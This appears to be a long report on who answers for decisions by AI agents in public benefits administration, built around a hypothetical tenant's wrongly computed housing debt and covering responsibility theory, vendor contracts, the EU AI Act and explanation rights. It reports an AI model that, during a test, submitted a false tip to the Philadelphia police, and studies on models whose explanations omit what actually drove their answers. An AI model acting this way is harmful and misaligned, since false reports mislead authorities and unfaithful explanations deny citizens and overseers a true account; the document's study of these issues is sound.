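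Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI produces too many responsible people. He understands responsibility as moral answerability: others can ask a person to justify what they did, and sometimes have a right to an answer. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- They caused the harm or contributed to it.
- They already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

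Kiener calls this strict answerability because it does not require fault. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who does nothing wrong but runs over a child through bad luck. The driver still cannot say that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement and an account of the precautions he took. Kiener explains this with an idea from John Gardner: when we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay or accept punishment however careful they were.

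Many philosophers would deny that the driver in this example is answerable. On the more common view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument for his view and offers it as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver.

If Kiener is right, Ms K. has many people to question, because the developer, the manager and the vendor's engineers all contributed to her debt and had some duty to guard against such errors. Each is fully answerable, because responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. In practice, however, nobody can question them all, and picking one seems arbitrary and unfair. He considers this dilemma the real problem with AI and responsibility.

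Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they are, much as they create an obligation by making a promise. They take on an obligation to explain, apologise and follow up, which does not require them to be at fault. He rejects a proposal that military commanders accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do, because blame requires fault and a declaration cannot create it. In his view, only people involved in developing or using the system can make themselves answerable, since an apology from a stranger would be meaningless or even insulting.

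Few people will volunteer to answer for everything an AI agent does, so Kiener suggests making it a condition of certain posts. An agency could require its head of housing allowances to accept this before the agent goes into use. Nobody could then complain that Ms K. had singled her out unfairly.

The suggestion is sensible, but it does not give Ms K. a reason for the debt. According to Kiener, the lorry driver may discharge his duty by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. An official who said this about the €630 would be sincere but would not have explained why the agency is claiming it. The agency has to justify its claim or drop it. For that, the official needs to know which payment the agent misread, and a declaration cannot provide this information.

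### Group agents and legal personality

Courts and parliaments hold government agencies to account even though agencies are not human. The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to such organisations. An organisation can pursue aims and reach conclusions that are not simply those of any one member, and we treat it as responsible for them. List tentatively argues that an AI system could qualify on similar grounds, in which case the system itself would fill the responsibility gap. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if someone has arranged to take on the liability.

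The comparison with organisations works less well when a forum asks a question. If a court wants to know why a housing agency acted as it did, an official finds the file and appears in person, and may go to prison for lying. The organisation answers through its members. An AI agent has no members, so it cannot answer this way.

List's idea may therefore fit the whole arrangement better than the agent alone. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that responsibility gaps from AI reduce either to the problem of many hands or to a question about responsible collectives. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) uses "co-agency" for responsible action that humans and machines produce jointly. This describes quite well how Ms K.'s debt came about, but she cannot write to a network of people and software or appeal against it. The arrangement can answer only if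 some legal body represents all of it, and the agency is the obvious candidate.

A legislature could instead give AI agents a limited legal personality. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for this. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having a vote or being considered conscious. Its main precedent is maritime law. Because a ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. Similarly, an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could outlive its owner, and a court might then seize its funds or stop its software. Where an owner exists, the paper suggests a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a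 slave trade with and that capped the master's liability.

Others have found this unconvincing. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports the worry that an AI system cannot go to jail and may have no assets beyond what its creators gave it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that the European Union has withdrawn its proposal for "electronic personhood", and cites the legal scholar Baeyaert, who would grant AI limited recognition in particular fields but leave ultimate liability with humans. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a technical system that attaches every obligation to an existing legal person, under which nobody could register an agent without a clear owner, and an agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority to act. The paper leaves open whether the law should one day recognise such agents as persons.

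Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring every agent to have an owner would be enough, because owners die or hide, and those who remain can argue that they did not foresee what the agent would do. These problems are serious for agents that trade on markets, but much less so for agents in government. Ms K. knows which agency sent the letter, and the agency will not disappear. If the appeals body can correct a wrong decision, she does not need to show that the agency foresaw the error.

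Separate personality could even leave her worse off. If the agent had its own fund and the agency's liability were limited to it, a large enough error would leave some people uncompensated. Leibo and colleagues mention that Albania's government claimed in 2025 to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, to reduce corruption. An AI system may have no relatives to favour, but parliament cannot question it about a bad contract in any way that matters to it. Some human would still have to answer for the software, and calling it a minister makes it harder to see who that is.

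### Starting from the person affected

Most of these arguments focus on whether the actor qualifies as one that can answer. Making Systems Answer, a project at the University of Edinburgh, focuses on the people whom automated decisions harm. Its team of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists calls them "patients of responsibility" and asks what they are owed. The answers can include explanations, apologies, compensation and promises to change.

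*Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) reports tentative findings from 12 preliminary conversations, 13 interviews and focus groups on health, finance and government. Participants wanted to know how a system worked, why it produced a result and who else relied on it. When little was at stake, they would accept answers from the system itself, as long as these were accurate and brief and allowed for follow-up questions. That finding does not cover high-stakes decisions, such as one about a debt that threatens someone's rent.

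*Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype chatbot that mediates between an organisation and a person the organisation has harmed. The dialogue has three stages. In the explanation stage, the chatbot gives the reasons for a decision and the person can dispute them. In the action update stage, the organisation checks the disputed information and may change the decision. In the remedy stage, the two sides try to agree on a remedy such as compensation or a change to the system. The chatbot passes on questions it cannot answer, and the person can ask for a human at any point.

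The team showed how this would work using the case of Kathryn, a real patient with endometriosis. A hospital stopped her opioid medication because an automated score put her at high risk of addiction. The score wrongly included her sick pets' prescriptions. In the demonstration, the chatbot suggests questions for Kathryn to ask and explains the score. When she says the information is wrong, it connects her to a representative. The hospital verifies her claim and resumes the treatment, and she accepts the remedy it offers.

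Ms K.'s complaint would fit this pattern. She would say that the €525 was back pay, and the chatbot would have to find an official who could check. The prototype resembles a help line whose staff must pass objections on, which is more than many people get now. But the hospital, or in her case the agency, still decides whether to change anything, and it may decline because a change would cost too much. The chatbot is therefore at best a route to a forum, and Ms K. would still need an appeals body if the agency refused.

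*Understanding user trust and expectations in answerable sociotechnical systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a later user study by part of the team, found that explanations and remedies from a mediator did not affect how much people trusted an organisation. Agencies that hope to gain public trust with a chatbot may be disappointed. But the result is little evidence of whether the tool gets wrong decisions corrected, which would matter more to Ms K.

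### Whether the output is a decision at all

If the agency is to answer for the agent's decisions, the law has to recognise them as the agency's decisions. The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that the law may not do so. In December 2014 the tax office sent Mr Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included interest. He paid, but the office later demanded further interest. An official had generated the letter by entering some details into a template system, and had not read it before it went out.

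Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision ordinarily requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Nobody had reached the conclusion that the letter appeared to express. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of a decision has to adapt to the way public bodies now make decisions, sometimes without any human thought. He also objected to letting an authority send out what looks like a decision and later disown it by pointing to what its official had in mind.

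Nobody at the housing agency reached a conclusion about Ms K.'s income either, so on the majority's test the agent's letter might not be a decision. That could help her, because the agency would have no valid basis for the debt, but it could hurt her if the law allows appeals only against decisions. The worst possibility is that the agency could enforce the agent's letters when they suit it and disown them when they do not. Mr Pintarich lost the benefit of a letter in his favour because it was not treated as a decision.

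Unlike the tax official, who did not mean to waive the interest, the housing agency deliberately authorised its agent to change payments and open debts. A court might treat that authorisation as the necessary human conclusion. Legislatures can also settle the matter, as Australia's social security law does by treating a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision of the head of the department. Under such a rule, Ms K. would know whose decision she is challenging, but the head of the department would have no particular knowledge of her back pay.

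### What each meaning demands of the agent's design

To answer for its own actions, an agent would need an identity that survived updates to its model, money or insurance of its own, and motives that its operator could not edit. The last requirement is unattractive in government because the more firmly a developer fixes an agent's motives, the harder it is for officials to correct the agent when those motives turn out to be wrong. An agency would give up control to gain a defendant that nobody needs, since the agency itself can be the defendant.

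If the agent only supplies the account, it needs no motives or money, but it does need good records. As it works, it should record which payments it found, how it categorized each one and which instruction it applied. It should keep these records separate from any explanation a model writes later, so that an official can tell which is which. It should also pass any objection to someone with the authority to act on it. Its letters should name the responsible office and avoid phrases such as "I have decided", which encourage people to blame the software.

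When the whole arrangement is the actor, the design has to cover more than the agent. Every permission needs a named official who can withdraw it, and every version of the instructions needs an author. The mechanism in *Law at the Speed of AI* would help, because an agent whose credentials had expired could no longer change anyone's payments. Ms K. should not have to know any of this. She would write to the agency, and the appeals body could trace her €630 back to the person who left "regular monthly income" undefined.

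## Why the vendor's account is not enough

Tracing Ms K.'s €630 back to its source requires facts that the agency may not have, because agencies usually buy at least part of an AI agent. One company develops the language model, another adds the software loop and tools that make it an agent, and the agency sets the instructions and permissions. Sometimes one company does both of the first two jobs, and sometimes there are more suppliers, such as a firm that hosts the software. When something goes wrong, the agency may have little to give an appeals body except a statement from its vendor.

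### Who knows what about the €630

Suppose the appeals body asks why the agent counted Ms K.'s back pay as regular income. The income tool may have returned a single total of €1,950, so the model's input didn't show that €525 of it was back pay. Or the tool may have returned two labelled payments, which the model added together. Or the model may have applied "regular monthly income" correctly until an update, even though nobody had defined the term. Each fault would produce the same debt and letter but require a different repair.

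| Party | What it could tell the appeals body | What it would not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Which version of the model ran that day, when it last changed and how it did in testing | What housing law counts as regular income |
| Agent builder | What the income tool returned and which steps followed | Whether the model had changed, unless the developer announced it |
| Agency | The law, the instructions, the permissions and Ms K.'s file | What the model received from the tool, unless the agency has the log |

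The agent builder could establish that the tool returned two payments, but not whether the law treats them differently. The developer could confirm that it updated the model on 3 March, but only the agency would notice that complaints about back pay began that week. Together, the three could probably find the step that went wrong, but they might still not know why the model took it, since even its developer cannot reliably interpret its workings.

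The vendor may also owe compensation or lose the contract if its tool was at fault, so it has a reason to suspect the agency's instructions first. An agency that cannot check what its vendor tells it may act on an error for years, as the British Post Office did when it prosecuted branch managers using evidence from its Horizon accounting system.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through their website about unsolved murders. Its developer, Anthropic, had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in a form, claiming to have seen someone in the area who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything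 destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their own records. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

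The police had the tip without knowing what it was. Anthropic ran the test but took ten weeks to notice what its model had done. The police could not question anyone until the company told them there was something to ask about.

This was Anthropic's own test, not an agent the police had chosen to use. An agency with a contract would be in a stronger position to demand information, but it too would need to know that something had happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of incident, some on US government websites. It omits the organisations' names and some of the detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It reports minimal real-world impact from the cases the company has "identified to date". That may well be right, and the company did publish the cases,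 but outsiders cannot tell how many it has missed.

### What test scores leave out

Vendors can offer test results as a substitute for this kind of detail. The usual form is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on public administration research to work out what a benchmark would need before a public body could learn much from it:

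- It tests a process in which later tasks depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and data are realistic, and common tasks appear more often than rare ones.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or face the same legal requirements.
- It reports what the agent costs to run.
- It reports fairness, for example whether the agent does worse for some groups of people.

They then used a language model to assess more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering subjects such as court administration, climate finance and logistics. About 21% of the papers reported cost and 2% reported fairness. Only one benchmark reported both.

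These counts are rough. When the researchers labelled a sample of 54 papers themselves, they often disagreed with the language model about which benchmarks were process-based, and the model applied that label about three times as often as they did. This suggests that the real shortage is, if anything, worse than the counts indicate. Better benchmarks may have appeared since the paper came out in January 2026, but a vendor that relies on a newer benchmark should be able to show that it meets these criteria.

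The lack of fairness figures would matter a great deal to Ms K. An agent might handle 10,000 cases, 500 of them involving back pay, and get every ordinary case right but misread 200 of the 500. Its 98% accuracy would look excellent in a sales presentation, yet tenants with back pay would face a 40% chance of a wrong decision. Another agent could also score 98% with its errors spread evenly across all cases, and the agency could not tell the two apart from the score.

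A benchmark also supplies its own tools and instructions, which will differ from the agency's. The German district of Borken, for example, had to try its agent on checking applicants' assets to find out how often it made mistakes at that task.

### Trade secrets in court

When an agency wants more than a score, the vendor may claim that the details are a trade secret. Courts have dealt with this claim in cases about older and simpler software.

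In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the company that sold the program kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the judge had not violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that in later cases judges may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing a score must warn that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

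The right to check the inputs would not help Ms K much, because the register's figure of €1,950 is correct. The error lies in what the agent did with that figure.

A federal court in Texas was less accepting of secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district used scores from the software company SAS as grounds for dismissing teachers. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, but SAS refused to reveal its method even to the district. The court rejected the teachers' other claims but allowed their due process claim to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge thought that if a public body bases such decisions on a secret algorithm and this denies people due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy, not to make the company reveal its secret. The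 parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) shows that secrecy can hide serious flaws in a formula. Idaho used a formula it had developed itself, without a vendor, to cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. When they asked how it worked, the state called it a trade secret. Their lawyers obtained the formula through the lawsuit, which revealed that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as unreliable before building it. A federal court held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process.

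Spain's highest court went furthest and ordered the release of the source code of BOSCO, software that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for information about BOSCO in 2018. The national transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code, and two lower courts agreed. They accepted that the code was the ministry's intellectual property and that releasing it would endanger personal data. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) objects to the use of intellectual property as an excuse for secrecy about programs that decide on people's rights.

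In September 2025, the Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies. Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* takes the ruling to mean that the state cannot use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

One of the lower courts had also reasoned that BOSCO was merely a tool and that judges could still review each decision for legality. Such review can work for someone like Ms K., who knows about her own back pay. But many people never learn that a refusal was wrong, and it might take years of separate appeals to uncover a faulty rule that a programmer could spot in the code.

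The Spanish ruling is of limited use for AI agents. The ministry owned BOSCO, so the case did not test an outside company's rights. BOSCO's code also contained the rules it applied, which an agent's code might not. The Houston approach suits purchased agents better because it lets a vendor keep its secret. But an agency that cannot give people a fair procedure without that information has to stop using the agent for decisions that require one. The agency therefore has a strong reason to agree on access with the vendor before it buys.

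### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons to keep some things private. In the BOSCO case, a senior government IT official warned that someone who studied the code could find a flaw unknown to the ministry and exploit it without detection. The program handled information about disability and domestic violence and was connected to tax and social security databases. An agent that can change payments would be an even more attractive target. It also reads applicants' documents, so a person who knew its exact instructions might word a document to exploit them.

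The commercial argument against disclosure is that a company will not invest in a product its competitors can copy. If public contracts required full disclosure, some vendors might refuse to bid and others would charge more, which would hurt small municipalities most.

These arguments are stronger against publishing everything than against allowing any inspection, because an auditor can inspect a system under a duty of confidentiality and a court can examine evidence in private. Much of what a forum needs also does not belong to the vendor. The agency wrote the instructions, and the record of how the agent classified Ms K.'s payments reveals very little about how to build a competing product.

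Confidential inspection still leaves Ms K. dependent on the auditor's word, which is hard to defend when the facts concern her own case. As for security, instructions tend to leak, so an agency should be reluctant to let an agent open debts if anyone who knew its instructions could easily manipulate it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 settles some of this by law instead of leaving it to negotiation. It divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include any that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits, so Ms K.'s agent would very likely count as high-risk.

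The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must be able to record events automatically. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system. Some affected people have a right to an explanation.

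The developer of a general-purpose model has a separate duty to give technical information, but not trade secrets, to companies that build on the model. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must generally agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give it.

An agency can become a provider without intending to. If it buys a general office assistant and uses it to cut housing allowances, it has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The agency then takes on the provider's duties, including documentation and testing, for a product whose inner workings it has never seen.

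The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until December 2027, an agency that wants documentation and logs for a benefits agent mostly has to obtain them by contract.

### Caputo's proposals

American law has no equivalent division of duties, although federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adapting the way courts already review agencies. Courts normally examine the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons behind a decision.

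Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" to that record. It would document the purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions of each AI system used in an administrative action. A dossier for the housing agent would bring together facts that the developer, the agent builder and the agency now hold separately. It would be much less useful if the agency copied the evaluation results from the vendor's brochure.

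The second proposal is a "material-model-change trigger", which specifies when an update to a system amounts to amending the rule it applies. The agency would then have to go through a new legal process, as if it had amended the rule itself. If an update led the housing agent to start counting back pay as regular income, thousands of tenants would in effect be subject to an income rule that no legislature or official had adopted. Such changes are hard to notice, because an agency would need to run the same test cases before and after every update, and it can only do so if it knows when updates happen.

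Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would defer less to an agency's expertise and instead check that it had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo expects this to save work, because one evaluation can support many decisions. This check is a sensible way to judge whether an agency was entitled to use an AI agent at all, but not to decide an individual appeal like Ms K.'s.

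### What the contract has to secure

Most of these arrangements depend on information that only the vendor can provide, and an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. At a minimum, it needs four things:

- It needs access to logs. The agency should receive the full record of every case in a form it can read without the vendor's help, and be free to show it to courts, auditors and the person concerned.
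- It needs fixed versions. The vendor should name the exact version of the model and not replace it without the agency's agreement. Developers retire old models, so the contract should also keep a version available for as long as people can appeal against its decisions.
- It needs notice of changes. This should cover the tools and any instructions the vendor has added as well as the model, and come early enough for the agency to test the new version.
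- It needs rights to test. The agency and its auditors should be able to run their own cases, including awkward ones such as back pay, before and after each change.

The Philadelphia incident suggests adding a deadline, perhaps a few days after discovery, for the vendor to report unintended actions. The vendor should also have a duty to look for them, since most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic had noticed anything.

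These terms can fail further up the supply chain. An agent builder may promise fixed versions in good faith, but if its own contract lets the model developer change the model at any time, it may be unable to keep that promise. The agency should therefore ask for evidence that the builder has obtained matching terms from the developer.

A small municipality may be unable to get such terms from a large company by itself. It could buy jointly with other municipalities, or choose a model it can run on its own servers, where nobody else can change it. If neither is possible, it can still let the agent gather documents and draft calculations, provided an official checks them against the file and makes the decision. That official could then answer for the result without asking the vendor.

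## Explanations: reasons for an action and causes of an output

Even if the agency has obtained everything it wanted from its vendor, including a full record of Ms K.'s case, it still has to decide what to tell her. If Ms K. asks why she owes €630, she may want to know how the agent arrived at the figure, what entitles the agency to the money, or why the agency lets software decide cases like hers. Each question calls for a different kind of explanation, and a language model can easily produce text that seems to answer all of them.

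### Three letters to Ms K.

A causal explanation identifies what made a system produce its output. Legal reasons are the facts and rules that justify an action. A justification of the whole system defends the decision to use it, including its effects on different groups of people. The political theorist Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency* that a justification, unlike a description of causes, appeals to a moral, political or legal standard.

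Suppose the income tool returned two payments and the register listed both as wages. A letter that gives only the causes might read:

> The AI agent found two payments in the income register for May, €1,425 and €525, both listed under "wages". It added up everything under that heading and used the total, €1,950, as your regular monthly income. In our tests, it usually ignored similar payments under other headings.

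Ms K. could dispute only the letter's account of what happened inside the software, and she would need an expert to do so. The letter would be useful to the engineer who has to repair the agent. But it gives Ms K. no reason to pay, because it contains no rule that connects the register's headings with her allowance.

A letter with legal reasons might read:

> Your housing allowance falls by 40 cents for each euro of regular monthly income above €1,425. One-off payments do not count. The income register shows wages of €1,950 for May, and we found no sign that any of this was a one-off payment. We have therefore reduced your allowance from €620 to €410 a month. We have assumed that you had the same income in the three months before, so you must repay €630.

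Ms K. can dispute two things in this letter without knowing anything about AI. She can send in the payslip showing that the €525 was back pay. She can also point out that her income in the earlier months was only €1,425, which would invalidate the debt even if the agency were right about May.

The agency would address a justification of the system to the public, for example on its website:

> We use an AI agent because officials took so long to process changes of income that many tenants built up large debts. In a test of 10,000 cases, the agent decided 98% correctly. All its mistakes concerned tenants with back pay, and it decided 40% of their cases wrongly. We accepted this because other tenants gain from faster decisions and anyone can appeal.

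Ms K. cannot get her debt cancelled by disagreeing with this statement. But she and a tenants' association can ask why people with irregular pay should bear all the errors, and a member of parliament can put the question to the minister.

An agency can provide these explanations separately. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues) distinguishes information that the operator provides unasked from information that people have to seek out. Legal reasons clearly belong in the first group, since Ms K. needs them to decide whether to appeal. The agency could publish its justification of the system and supply the causes of an output on request.

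### The duty to give reasons

Many legal systems oblige public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places this duty on the EU's own administration as part of a right to good administration. German law requires a written decision to include the main facts and legal grounds that led the authority to make it. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and courts require them in many situations. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that courts must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend the action later on new grounds.

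Reasons help the person affected decide whether to appeal, and they give a court something to review. Having to write them also makes the writer more careful. A caseworker who had to write down why €525 was regular income might have looked for evidence and found that it was back pay. Requiring an AI agent to give reasons doesn't ensure that it has checked, because a language model can write "we found no sign that any of this was a one-off payment" without having looked.

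The rule in *Chenery* matters more when agencies use AI agents, because a model can compose a lawful-sounding reason for almost any result in seconds. An agency that could add reasons during an appeal could almost always produce another. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI could make American agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

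German law requires an authority to state the grounds that moved it, which assumes that the reasons in the letter were also the causes of the decision. Lawyers usually need not question that assumption when an official decides, but it may be false when an agent does. German law also lets authorities omit reasons for some decisions made with automatic equipment, if the individual case does not call for them. That may be sensible for a routine printout, but a decision that imposes a new debt plainly calls for reasons.

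### Explanation rights in the EU

The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned a private company but interpreted a right that people also have against public bodies. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked how she had been assessed, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret. The information it gave her included a score that indicated very good credit standing, which on the face of it should have got her the contract.

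The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them contest a decision, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company does not meet the requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the automated process in detail. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must turn to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

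The housing agency therefore could not simply send Ms K. the agent's full record, or a readable story that the agent made up afterwards. Dun & Bradstreet presumably knew its own formula, but the housing agency may not know which principle its agent applied to the €525, and would have to find out by testing.

This right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, so an agency might escape it by having an official approve each decision. Article 86 of the AI Act is wider in this respect, because it applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. Someone who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand that the deployer clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Ms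 K. would direct her demand to the agency, which could not refer her to its vendor.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only for people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it may have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

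An agency might satisfy Article 86 with a letter stating that an AI agent classified Ms K.'s income and an official approved the result. The letter would describe the system's role truthfully but would not explain why the agent counted her back pay.

### Planting a hint

An explanation is faithful if it names what determined the output, and plausible if it sounds convincing. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that models may get better at giving plausible explanations without getting better at giving faithful ones, which can result in a "fabricated paper trail". Rystrøm and colleagues add that fluent, humanlike explanations can seem authoritative even when they are unfaithful.

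Since nobody can reliably interpret a large model's workings, researchers test explanations from outside, by changing the input and watching what happens. One common test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher asks the question again and adds a hint, such as the user's own opinion that the answer is B.
3. If the model now switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch.
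4. The researcher checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long working text before they answer. Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those cases and the most faithful in 89.9%. The models acknowledged hints that gave a user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

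Young also counted keywords separately in the working text and the final answer, and found that about 87.5% of the working texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. A decision letter is a final answer, so an agency that keeps only its agent's letters may be discarding the text more likely to acknowledge what influenced the decision. These percentages are approximate, since three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

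In a housing office, the hint might be a note in Ms K.'s file from a caseworker who once suspected her of hiding income. If that note led the agent to count the €525, and the letter mentioned only the income register, she would have no chance to dispute the suspicion.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the test, arguing that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems fair, since an explanation can omit one influence and still be correct about the others. Newer models also switch their answers because of planted hints less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine.

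### Editing the case

A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case, so faithfulness can also be tested without tricks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, using seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a case and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

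The score measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

A score of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it does not help, and a negative score means it misleads. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so the best explanations removed roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations therefore give some information about how the models decide, but much less than a citizen would hope to get from a decision letter.

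Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on the model knowing anything about itself.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The rate for the strongest models is about 7%. If an agency's letters misled readers this badly at the same rate, 700 out of 10,000 letters would do so.

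These were short yes-or-no tasks, so the scores may not carry over to an agent that works through several steps. Scores varied by subject, from 0.06 for moral dilemmas to 0.43 for diabetes. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical, and the same seems true where a debt could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

Other research is similarly mixed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both human participants and models predict behaviour, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers edited the cases. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes earlier findings on faithfulness as "mixed-to-negative".

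### One hundred variants of Ms K.'s case

The agency could run the editing test itself. The following numbers are invented. When an official asks the agent why it counted Ms K.'s €525 as regular income, it replies that she receives the payment every month. An engineer suspects that it simply counts everything the register lists as wages.

To find out, the engineer makes 100 copies of the file in a test system that cannot change real payments. The extra payment is monthly in half of the copies and one-off in the rest. Within each group, the register lists the payment as wages in half of the copies and under another heading in the others. The same version of the agent then processes all 100 files.

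| Edited case (25 files each) | Agent counts the payment | Correct predictions from the agent's reason | Correct predictions from the engineer's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurs, listed as wages | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| One-off, listed as wages | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Recurs, listed under another heading | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| One-off, listed under another heading | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 52 | 54 | 96 |

Suppose a colleague who knows the original result but has heard neither explanation predicts 60 of the 100 outcomes correctly. The agent's reason scores (0.54 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = −0.15, which is worse than no explanation. The engineer's explanation scores (0.96 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.90.

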